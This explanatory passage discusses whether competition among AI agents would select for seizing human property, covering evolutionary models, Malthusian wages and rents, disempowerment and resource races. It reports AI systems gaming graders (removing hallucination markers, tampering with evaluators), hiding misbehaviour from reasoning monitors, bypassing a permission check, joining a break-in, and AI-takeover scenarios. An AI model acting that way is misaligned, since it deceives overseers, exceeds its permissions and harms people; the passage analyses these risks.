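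Airlines have an unusually good reason to care about safety because their customers are on the plane. The family whose land Birch takes may never buy anything from Birch, and Birch's customers may pay lower prices because the land was cheap. Customer choice therefore protects people much less from expropriation than from crashes, so protection from expropriation has to come mostly from regulators and courts. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, since it has so many uses and even its developers understand it poorly.

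### What happens when people choose their AIs

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions without building a model. Cowen asked how well tested a model should be before its author announces a probability of doom above 80%, as Hendrycks had. He also suggested two things any model should include.

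One argument is that people will use and recommend AIs that please them, at least in the early days, so AIs will evolve to please people. The other is that people can make contracts with AI agents, as they do with employees. In economic theory, an employer can get the best possible work from an agent that doesn't mind risk, for example by charging it a fixed fee and letting it keep everything it earns beyond that. If an agent does no work, people may stop investing in it, which is also a form of selection.

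Both suggestions mainly protect the people who do the choosing and contracting. They do little for people who own something an AI agent seeks but are not its users. A contract also needs someone to enforce it, because an agent that can keep a site without paying the fee has no financial reason to pay.

Mohseni's model supplies some of the mathematics that Cowen asked for, but it includes monitors rather than the users he wanted. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to his request. In its model, aligned AI agents use some of their resources to serve humans, while self-directed agents use all of theirs to copy themselves. Serving humans does not by itself give aligned agents an advantage, because prosperous humans can be useful to every lineage, including those that did nothing for them. Alignment spreads only if humans favour the aligned agents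 in particular.

A crash gives humans the chance to do this. Copies of one AI model share the same weights (the numbers that training sets) and often the same infrastructure, so a single fault can stop thousands of them at once. Humans do much of the repair, and after a regional blackout, for instance, crews could reconnect Alder's data centres before Birch's. Alignment then slows a lineage down in normal times but helps it survive a crash.

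Some invented figures show how this can pay. Suppose each self-directed agent normally leaves three copies and each aligned agent leaves two. One period in ten brings a crash, after which humans restore every aligned agent and no others. If a fraction *f* of a lineage is aligned, its long-run growth rate is

0.9 ln(3 − *f*) + 0.1 ln *f*

which is highest when *f* is 0.3. An entirely self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first crash, and then dies out. But suppose some self-directed agents also survive crashes, either because they can repair themselves or because humans restore them by mistake. Once a quarter of them survive, the lineage that grows fastest has no aligned agents at all.

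Lo and Zhao derive thresholds of this kind and find that selection can push a population past them. Lineages gain by learning to repair themselves. As AI agents multiply, humans' limited help reaches a smaller fraction of them. Working out which agents deserve help also takes effort, and humans who skip it can do better than those who don't, because everyone shares the benefit. Even if some alignment survives, it may be too little to stop the human population from shrinking.

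Lo and Zhao's model supports Cowen's argument as long as AI agents need people and people can tell which agents to reward. It also qualifies Hendrycks's claim about kin, because accurate rewards can take the place of relatedness in Hamilton's rule. If AI agents cannot repair themselves at all, a decline in the human population weakens them too, and under the model's assumptions this stops AI from driving humans to extinction.

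### When AI agents choose, fund and build other AI agents

Boudry and Friederich pointed out that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with slight variations. AI systems have since taken over some of the work of producing and testing variants. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), in which AI agents change their own code, test the new versions and keep the successful ones for later generations. A research agent called AIDE² (2026) also modifies its own code and evaluates the results.

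Companies now also run AI agents in large populations. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that roughly 10,000 agents had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, in about 88 hours. The agents tried different approaches, shared what they found and built on the promising results. This shows how quickly AI agents can produce variants and select among them, although these agents were searching for a proof rather than competing for land or money.

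Boudry and Friederich argue that AI agents which plan their own successors would not be under blind selection, and that superintelligent agents would hardly leave their evolution to chance. They may be right about both, but this doesn't protect human property. Suppose Alder's and Birch's agents both design their successors carefully, but only Alder's design theirs to respect human property. If taking property helps a firm grow, Birch still outgrows Alder, because each firm controls its own successors but not which firm grows faster. Selection between them would end only if they agreed on limits or had limits forced on them.

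AIs that design other AIs could also turn agents into takers directly. If Alder and Birch are the same size and whoever trains Alder's successors turns one in a hundred of them into takers, the takers' share rises by about half a percentage point that year, twice what Birch gains by growing at 6% instead of 5%. Retraining, which protected humans when people controlled it, would then work against them.

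Lo and Zhao estimate how much faster evolution could be when agents direct it. In their simulations, the environment changes, and only one individual in ten thousand has the behaviour best suited to the new conditions. Natural selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99% of the growth lost to outdated behaviour. If individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, this takes 22 generations. If they generate ten variants of themselves in each generation and keep the best, it takes about four.

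The result depends on what the agents count as best. When Lo and Zhao give the agents a wrong target, a wider search only brings them to it sooner. Something similar happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect made-up tool use. In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake, because lineages with the right behaviour grow faster. They treat this as helpful, but in their model the right behaviour is whichever makes a lineage grow fastest. If designers aim for restraint and lineages that take resources grow faster, the same selection gradually removes the restraint.

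Human tests can also select for agents that hide what they do. Boudry and Friederich objected that an agent which conceals its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness comes from. In their paper on coevolution, Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. Having a score to improve was enough to produce this behaviour, without any wish to survive or spread. In 2026, roughly 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

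Behaviour like this matters for evolution only if later agents inherit it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two coding agents find the same way around a permission check. One uses it and keeps no record. The other saves it as a skill, scores well and uses it again, and developers then train a new model on its work, so only the second agent passes the shortcut on. Developers could stop this with a security check when they decide which agents to keep. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents will intrude on other people's computers, but it does not show that intruders leave more successors.

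How close AI is to evolving in the wild is still disputed. The abstract of a 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, reproduced by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called their view of how near it is "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against serious damage. The principle supports acting early, but it is not evidence that the danger is nearer than Boudry thinks.

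They mainly recommend keeping AI reproduction under centralised human control, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says they want to be "absolute and complete". This standard is demanding because a single firm outside the system could start a feral population. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators cannot apply the distinction between breeding and wild selection until they can measure when a system has become able to evolve. An AI-run firm could move gradually from breeding to wild selection, with people still signing off each new version while its agents decided what to build, what to buy and which successors to fund.

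## The Malthusian version, in which competition leaves no surplus

The Malthusian version of the argument adds that agents will have no surplus once they have multiplied. If AI agents can copy themselves faster than the economy grows, their numbers rise until each one earns just enough to keep running. Such an agent has nothing to spare, so it could not keep running if it left a human's farm alone when taking it would be profitable.

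*Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) traces the idea of a Malthusian trap to Thomas Robert Malthus's *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). In a farming valley with a fixed amount of land, for example, a better plough raises the harvest, so families eat better and more of their children survive. When those children grow up, the best fields are already in use, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the last, and food per person falls. The population keeps growing until income is back at subsistence, the level at which a couple can raise just enough children to replace itself. The better plough therefore leaves the valley with more people but no higher income per person.

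Over the last few centuries, people have mostly become richer, contrary to the Malthusian prediction. The economist Robin Hanson (*If Uploads Come First*, 1994) thinks selection would eventually favour people who want large families, but a few centuries is only about a dozen generations, too few for this to have happened. If economic growth keeps speeding up, the economy will also grow faster than the human population can.

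Children also do not reliably take after their parents. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that averaged nine children per family for a century. If every couple in such a group had ten children, the group would grow fivefold in a generation if all of them stayed, but not at all if four in five left. A firm that copies an AI agent faces neither problem, because the copy can start work at once and has the same goals as the original.

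### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Hanson worked out the economics for uploads, computer models of particular human brains detailed enough to behave like the originals. One of his examples is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if the copy would earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, she agrees even if the copy must borrow to buy its own hardware. So she keeps agreeing to copies until the wage falls to her minimum. Even a few lawyers like her can bring down the wage for the whole profession, and many of the lawyers who remain will be copies of one person.

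Hanson argues that selection would change what uploads want, so that they would accept wages most people would refuse. As wages fall, the work goes to capable people who value life even when it is hard, and lenders seek them out because they are the most likely to repay. In the long run he expects lineages to maximise their financial return and give up "frills", meaning consumption that doesn't pay for itself in productivity. Uploads who make copies just for company also lose out, because they spend money on copies that don't earn enough.

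Uploads don't exist yet, and Hanson's reason for expecting them before human-level AI now looks weak. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book on the scenario, he projected that ordinary software would take two to four centuries to reach human level. He based this on AI researchers, who had typically told him that their fields had come 5 to 10% of the way in twenty years. Hanson never claimed much precision for the details, and Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson put the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand.

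But the mechanism depends on cheap copying, and AI agents can be copied cheaply without anyone scanning a brain. Wages might fall sooner with AI agents than with uploads. Hanson's investors had to search for people willing to work for very little, whereas a developer can train an agent to work for the cost of its electricity and hardware.

### When restraint becomes a luxury

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) applies the same reasoning to anything of value that competitors could give up. He imagines rats on an island with so much food that they have time to make art. Their numbers grow until food is short. One sect then abandons art to spend more time foraging. Slightly fewer of its members die, so after enough generations no rat makes art.

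In another of Alexander's examples, a coffee plantation has to treat its workers and customers tolerably because it needs them to work and to buy, but it has no such reason to respect the burial ground of a tribe it doesn't employ. He grants that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers, and coordination have so far kept the world from becoming like the island, but he expects technology to weaken the first three.

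The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines that some agents spend part of their resources on things such as friendship and play, while others spend everything on spreading. The second group could take over unless something controls the competition, even if their world contains little that anyone would value. To control it, he proposes a singleton, which is a single decision-making body at the highest level.

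In a Malthusian economy, sparing human property could become an expense like art or play. Suppose Alder's agents earn exactly what they cost to run, and then give up 1% of their income to avoid disturbing a human town. They can no longer afford to replace every copy that wears out, and Birch's agents take the place of the missing copies.

Limits on growth within one solar system would not stop this selection, because lineages in a Malthusian economy keep replacing each other after growth stops. If Alder and Birch start at the same size but Alder's agents average 1% fewer successors each, Birch becomes a hundred times larger than Alder after about 460 rounds of replacement. If a round lasts a week, that takes about nine years.

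*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume entirely selfish behaviour, and that niceness could win if behaviour were only 95% selfish. A little goodwill could help competitors agree on rules and keep to them. But without such rules, agents at subsistence cannot give anything up for long, however much they care about others.

A better objection is that respecting property may be profitable. Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse to lend to an upload if any copy in its family had deliberately defaulted. A lineage that wanted to keep borrowing would then honour its debts purely for profit. The Malthusian argument therefore still depends on the premises that taking resources requires little expenditure (premise 3) and goes largely unpunished (premise 4).

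### Falling wages and rising rents

Malthusian growth leaves workers with no surplus, but somebody else may still have one. Suppose 100 human families each own one acre of a county and one person from each family works. AI agents then arrive and do the same work equally well. Let output be

10 × √(acres × workers)

so that doubling the workers on the same land raises output by only about 40%. If employers compete, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, and the landowners get the rest. With this invented formula, that is always half.

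| Workers | Total output | Wage per worker | Rent per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 1 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 50 |

If an agent costs 0.5 to run, the population stops growing at 10,000, when the wage has fallen by 90% to 0.5. A person who owns no land and needs 2 to live cannot survive on that. But a family that owns an acre used to receive 10 in wages and rent and now receives 50 in rent alone, so it is five times as rich and nobody in it has to work.

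Hanson drew the same conclusion about his uploads. He expected total wealth to rise while wages fell, so ordinary people who spread their savings across land, shares and other assets could stop working and keep getting richer. But their descendants would own a shrinking fraction of total wealth, and he called such a lineage "rich but marginalized".

Recent models of full automation also predict falling wages. Two papers from 2025 assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work people can do. In *The Future of Work and Capital*, the human wage approaches zero as AGI capital grows without limit. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, AGI replaces people in every task, and the owners of AGI and other capital receive the entire surplus.

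Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), explain why this would break with the past. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, returns on it fall and wages rise. The share of income going to capital in developed countries has therefore stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent. Robots that need no workers would stay useful as they multiply, so capital's share would rise towards 100 per cent. Trammell and Patel expect that almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when this happens, or to their heirs.

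The economist Alex Imas doubts that anyone can forecast this reliably. In a 2026 interview with Patel, he describes an experiment in which people offered real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print by a person than for a unique print by an AI. When they learned that there would be 500 prints, their offers for the human one dropped a lot, but their offers for the AI one did not. Imas takes this as a sign that people pay for a connection with someone, which could keep wages up in work where customers want a human.

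Trammell says in the same interview that such work will probably remain a negligible share of spending. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia predicting that automation will soon give everyone enough yurts and yogurt, and that people will then spend all their money on singers, but people found many new things to buy. He also points out that no product is fully automated yet, counting the labour that went into the machines. By that measure, capital's share of the income from American computers and electronics has stayed at about 50 per cent.

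In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) also questions whether labour's share will fall to zero. If he and Imas are right, people without property are safer than the table suggests. Whether they are right matters less for the owners' rents, because AI agents can still bid for scarce land even if some humans earn good wages as singers or doctors.

### Who would receive the rents

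Human owners as a group could become very rich while most humans received almost nothing. Bond and Kremens (2024), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, ask whether automation would produce "affluent rentiers" alongside "impoverished workers". Today's distribution of wealth gives some reason to worry, since Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 per cent own no shares.

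Many people who do own assets own a kind that may lose value in an automated economy. Property, usually a home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. Most of a home's value comes from the building or from being near other people, and there may be little demand for either in such an economy. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If solar panels and robot factories ever make land scarce, the pasture will earn high rents, but the house may not.

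The same uncertainty applies to machines. In the table, rent rises because nobody can make more land. AI agents can make more robots and chips, so a human who owns only those might see their price fall.

### How owners could lose their rents

Human owners could lose their land gradually by selling it. A family that spends all its rent of 50 a year still keeps its acre, but if it wants to spend more, it can sell the acre to a lineage that spends nothing on pleasure and never needs to sell. At an interest rate of 5%, an acre that pays 50 a year is worth 1,000, so over several generations at least one heir is likely to sell. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses why inheritance becomes far more important after automation.

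Owners of other capital can also lose share by spending. Suppose all capital earns 5% a year, humans own 99% of it and spend 40% of what they earn, and an AI lineage owns the rest and spends nothing. Human capital grows by 3% a year and the lineage's by 5%, so the lineage owns half of everything after about 240 years. But by then the humans are about a thousand times richer than they were at the start.

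High rents also make land more tempting to steal. If guards and expected penalties cost the taker 20 a year, nobody gains by taking an acre that yields 5 a year, but taking one that yields 50 makes a profit of 30. The courts and fences that protected the family before the agents arrived may therefore fail to protect it afterwards, even if the agents have not become less honest.

The example also shows how much taking land could help a lineage multiply. Suppose Alder rents an acre and runs 100 agents there. They produce 100, of which half pays the rent and half covers their running costs. If Birch takes an acre and pays no rent, it can run up to 400 agents there, because 400 agents produce 200 and cost 200 to run. Or it can keep to 100 agents and invest the 50 it saves on rent each year.

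Alder is at a disadvantage as long as it pays rent. It could stop paying rent by buying the acre, but the price would reflect the rent.

If takers seized the whole county and multiplied as far as they could, it would hold 40,000 agents, who would produce 20,000 and use all of it to keep running. Competition would leave no surplus only in that case. While ownership holds, half of the county's output is surplus, which goes to human families.

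### Whether institutions would keep protecting owners

Most economic models of automation assume that owners keep what they own. Imas told Patel that none of his models with Trammell include political economy, meaning how governments and voters respond. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated key assumptions. Secure ownership is an easy assumption to overlook because people in rich countries can usually take it for granted.

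Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people can count on institutions to treat them well only because those institutions need them. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials. If a ruler harms too many people, tax revenue falls or the army refuses orders. If AI systems do most of the work, policing and administration, these pressures weaken, even if no AI seeks power. Governments and firms hand over more functions to AI because they fear losing to rivals that already have.

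Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, countries that live on oil revenue or similar income and so depend less on their citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and ignore many other people. But they still need human soldiers, and a state with automated forces would not.

Human ownership could slow this process. If people owned the AI firms and the land, a government that taxed profits and rents would still be taxing people, and rich owners could pay for lawyers and lobbyists. But an owner's bargaining position is weaker than a worker's. A worker taxed at 100% can stop working, leaving the government nothing to collect, but an acre produces the same harvest whoever receives the rent. In the example, a government could take the county's entire rent of 5,000 without losing any output, so the families would have to rely on votes, courts or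 force to keep it.

Redistribution, the obvious way to help people without property, carries a similar risk. Trammell and Patel think a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when a government pays its citizens instead of collecting taxes from them, it gains power over them. Hanson favoured taxing uploads over banning them, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose out. He admitted that, if wealth is counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. Agents living at subsistence, or the people who spoke for them, might object to such a tax.

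Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Rising rents alone would do this to the landless person in the example, but owners would reach the same point only after losing their property or their income from it.

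*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The criticism is fair for the early years, when firms still need human workers and governments still need human soldiers. Unrest could then slow automation or force governments to guarantee people an income.

But people may not see the danger in time to use that power. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for some years as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers might therefore feel most secure shortly before they lost their bargaining power. Those who waited for their pay to fall before buying land or demanding guarantees would have less money and influence to do so.

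## When human-held resources would matter in a race to expand

Competition can push AI agents to take human property only while that property is large enough to affect their growth. One objection is that it would soon be a tiny share of the available resources, because people own parts of a single planet and an expanding civilisation could reach billions of stars.

In a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Christiano guesses that by killing humans an AI would gain only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping Earth livable would delay an AI, because building at full speed would wreck the human habitat, but he thinks the delay would be "more like a month than a year".

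Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gives a similar figure for sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). The share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is (*r*/2*d*)², where *r* is Earth's radius and *d* is its distance from the Sun, or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ (one part in 2.2 billion). An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that share of the light by leaving a gap for Earth.

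Yudkowsky nonetheless expects AIs that don't care about people to leave no gap for sunlight to reach Earth. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, but he won't spend $77 on a goal he doesn't have. The size of the Solar System therefore adds little to the objection. An AI that wanted people to live wouldn't need a large Solar System, since eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

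Yudkowsky also doesn't think people could buy the sunlight. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but not that a trading partner's work is worth more than the land and sunlight that keep the partner alive. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their owners sent many to glue factories because their work no longer paid for their hay.

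Yudkowsky expects developers to replace any AIs that turn out to be content with a few solar panels. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. This is itself a selection argument, in which companies' choices make ambitious AIs more common.

Soares adds that an indifferent AI can harvest both the Sun and the living things on Earth, so it doesn't have to choose between them. Even a slight speed-up could be worth having, since the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

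Christiano agrees that an AI with no concern for people might kill them, but he thinks even slight kindness, which he considers plausible, would prevent this because sparing people would take so few of the AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is only about $100 a year. Yudkowsky and Soares think even slight concern would be very hard to build into an AI. But all three could be wrong about a competitive world, where sparing people may take much more than a billionth of an AI's resources.

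### A delay can cost one competitor far more than it costs everyone

If every AI system expands a few days later, AI systems as a whole end up with almost the same resources, but a single system that is a few days behind its rivals may lose much of its share to them. Christiano drew this distinction in the same comment. He thought AI systems at war might have to build quickly or take resources from humans to win, and he called this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

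Suppose there are 1,000 asteroids worth having, and Alder and Birch can each claim 100 a day. If both start today, each has 500 after five days. If both start three days late, each still gets 500 and can use them for billions of years. But if only Alder starts late, Birch claims 300 asteroids before Alder has any, and they split the other 700. Alder ends up with 350 and Birch with 650, so Alder gets 30% fewer asteroids than if both had started together.

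A short lead matters this much only when the rush is also short. If the same asteroids took five years to claim, a three-day lead would gain Birch less than one asteroid.

Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage and end them quickly. Even then, a few days' lead might decide which AI won, so an AI would still have an incentive to take human assets first.

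### How much of a head start a seizure buys

A lineage that seizes assets jumps ahead by the time it would have needed to grow that much on its own. If it doubles every *D* years, has size *S* and seizes assets worth *H*, its head start is

*D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*S*)

The table applies this to a lineage that doubles every year and seizes everything humans own. It assumes that the lineage can use the resources it seizes as effectively as those it already had.

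| Lineage's size compared with all human holdings | Head start |
|---|---|
| One-tenth | 3.5 years |
| Equal | 1 year |
| 10 times | 50 days |
| 100 times | 5 days |
| 1,000 times | Half a day |
| 1,000,000 times | 45 seconds |

A lineage that doubles every year needs ten years to grow from the size of all human holdings to a thousand times that size. Taking everything people own would put it a year ahead in growth at the start of that period, but only half a day ahead at the end. The pressure to take human resources should therefore be strongest early and then fade, unless dividends keep human holdings growing as fast as the lineage.

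Faster growth shortens both the dangerous period and the head start gained by taking human-held resources. A lineage that doubled every month would complete the same ten doublings in ten months, and taking those resources at the end would put it about an hour ahead.

Forethought estimates that the world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. Suppose a lineage owns $1 trillion of it and doubles its holdings every year. It would take between eight and nine years to match everyone else's present holdings through growth alone. Seizing 1% of those holdings would make it about five times as large and save it about 2.3 years of growth.

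But a lineage with $1 trillion would face governments and armies backed by the other $399 trillion. Small lineages benefit most from taking human assets, but they are also the least able to get away with it. The pressure becomes dangerous only if a lineage is at some point both strong enough to take those assets and small enough to benefit.

### What is scarce early, and who owns it

During that period, a lineage would most want things that take years to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates which mix of industries would let a fully automated economy grow fastest if all its output went into building more. The calculation uses American data on 398 industries, including what each one buys from the others and how quickly its equipment wears out.

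Construction would make up about 20% of that economy's output, compared with 5% today. Machinery would make up about 17%, sixteen times its present share, and the metal industries would also expand several times over. Robot factories and data centres together would account for only about 2%. An AI lineage might therefore have more use for a steelworks or a machine-tool factory than for another data centre, at least once it had enough chips to run the work.

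The same estimates suggest that energy would limit growth more than most minerals. If mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took ten times as much equipment, the economy's growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year. If extracting oil and gas took ten times as much, it would fall to 0.41.

Chip plants, by contrast, are scarce because making advanced chips takes many steps in several countries. Forethought expects that a country that cut itself off from trade would have to rediscover what companies such as ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, already know. A lineage that seized one plant could lose the parts and materials it gets from all the others.

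People own nearly all of these assets today, mostly through institutions. Private companies and public bodies own the power stations and grids. Listed companies own many of the chip plants, so savers and pension funds own them indirectly. In many countries the state owns the minerals underground and licenses companies to mine them. Public authorities own many ports, and a few companies and governments control most of the world's rockets and launch sites. The property that most families own directly, such as a house, would matter to an expanding lineage mainly for its land and grid connection.

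Under this pattern of ownership, early expropriation might happen without anyone being driven off the land. If AI agents already run a steelworks on behalf of its shareholders, they can take it by refusing to pay dividends, ignoring the shareholders' votes and sending the steel to their own lineage.

### How fast automated industry could double

The dangerous period lasts about ten doublings, so its length depends on how quickly industry can double. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years, assuming that all output goes into further growth and that there is no new technology beyond what automation requires.

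The author reaches the slower figure in steps, assuming factories run around the clock except during repairs. If labour were free, the economy would grow at 0.85 a year. Paying for robots and computing lowers this to 0.79. Poorer mines and the shift away from fossil fuels lower it to 0.70, and the wait for new buildings and equipment lowers it to 0.59. If people also consume part of the output, the economy might double every 1.2 to 2.2 years.

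At these rates, ten doublings would take about 7 to 22 years. Today's economy would also need several years to shift towards construction and heavy industry before it could grow at full speed.

Other estimates are less settled. Forethought expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AI can do all human work, and much shorter ones later. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines nine objections to very fast growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concludes that high confidence is unwarranted. It leaves some questions open, including those about physical bottlenecks.

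Present trends give little indication of how fast robots could multiply after full automation. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* extends current production trends to 2031 and gets about 75 million humanoid robots and 312 million drones. It calls the humanoid figure much more speculative, because the recent growth used to project it is probably abnormal.

How much a lineage reinvests may matter more than what it steals. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two equal countries that could each grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output after two years. A lineage would need to seize assets equal to its own to gain as much at once.

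### Keeping Earth livable while industry grows

A lineage could respect every property right and still kill people by making the planet too hot or poisoning the air. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research thinks that if AIs seized all power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. The AIs might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy.

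But Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a very slight wish to keep people alive could be enough for them to do so.

He lists three situations in which it wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered, or they might never get round to such a minor goal. They might also be competing in a huge industrial race that they couldn't coordinate to slow down, in which any one of them would have to give up a substantial fraction of its resources to spare people. He gives these exceptions about a 20% chance in total.

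That fraction could be large if lineages double quickly. If they double every year and only Alder pauses for a month, Alder will be about 6% smaller than an identical rival from then on. If they double every month, it will be half the rival's size. A delay that makes all AIs together lose less than a billionth could therefore make one of them lose half of its position, and a slight wish to spare people would not outweigh that loss.

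The choice of energy source could create a lasting difference in growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy running on fossil fuels could grow at 0.79 a year, compared with 0.50 on nuclear power and 0.45 on solar power with batteries. At those rates, a lineage that burned fossil fuels would double in size relative to a nuclear-powered rival every 2.4 years. The advantage would shrink as oil and gas became harder to extract. If they cost five times as much, the doubling would take nearly nine years.

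Coal would last longer, but burning it on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Selection could favour pollution more persistently than theft, because cheaper, polluting fuel makes a lineage grow faster every year, while a stolen power station gives it a single head start.

Heat is a later danger. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth, so energy use on Earth could double about thirteen times before it matched the sunlight. The planet would become hard to live on several doublings earlier. The threat to Earth's habitability could therefore be growing just as the reason to seize human property was fading.

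Greenblatt first guessed that, after an AI takeover, industrial growth would have a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of people and a 15% chance of causing extinction. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he later raised these to about 35% and 25%. None of these figures comes from a model, and he calls the topic very speculative.

One reader objects there that an AI with slight concern for humans may still leave them nothing. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends all her fruit money on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Likewise, an AI that slightly preferred a world with humans might always prefer another galaxy. Greenblatt replies that he means AIs that would actually give up a billionth of their resources, whatever else they could do with it. The disagreement is about what AI preferences will be like, and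 neither side has direct evidence from systems this powerful.

Some people who like much of Greenblatt's approach still expect a sharper split between very few deaths and near-total extinction. They think industry is unlikely to kill half of humanity by accident and leave the other half alone, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight. Either people would stop the AI early, or the AI would have a reason to exterminate them. Once hospitals, power grids and armies had failed, little would protect the survivors.

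### Selection for speed at a frontier

If lineages eventually race for other stars, selection could favour those that use up everything they reach. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who send out "seeds", small craft that land at an "oasis" such as a star, grow there and launch more. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it.

The result depends on how many new colonies each colony founds, which is

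*G* = seeds launched ÷ seeds needed for one to survive the trip

Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in a hundred survives, so *G* is 10. Some of its descendants could launch sooner or fly faster. They would have fewer seeds and lose a larger share of them on the way, but they could still increase in number while pulling ahead of the other colonies. Their own descendants could do the same, until a colony launched perhaps 200 seeds and only one survived. So *G* falls to 1 at the very front of the wave, where each colony uses its resources for speed and leaves only one successor.

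Hanson makes the same point without the mathematics in another essay, *The Great Filter*. Colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered by others.

In Hanson's model, colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up, so the wave of colonization can leave much of the region behind the frontier unused, which matters for people who live there. He suggests that our quiet part of the galaxy could be such a region. In a 1998 email discussion, Wei Dai asked whether competition would then affect only the borders of each region and not its interior. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but said a model would be needed to tell.

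However, the first wave would start from Earth. In two versions of the model, Hanson shows that colonists shaped by selection should not launch seeds until growth at home has slowed. Lineages good at winning the later race would therefore first grow in this solar system, where people's property is, until they could no longer grow fast here.

Restraint would be hard to enforce once the race began. Wei Dai and Hanson discussed "sooners", settlers who slipped into Oklahoma before the legal opening date. Colonists at the frontier already travel as fast as they can sustain, so Hanson argued that the effort needed to catch someone ahead of them would grow roughly exponentially with the lead. Any enforcers would have to be other colonists nearby.

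Selection of this kind needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so competition has many chances to act. If the first ships instead fly directly to distant galaxies, there are few generations, and colonists may keep strategies that competition over many hops would have eliminated.

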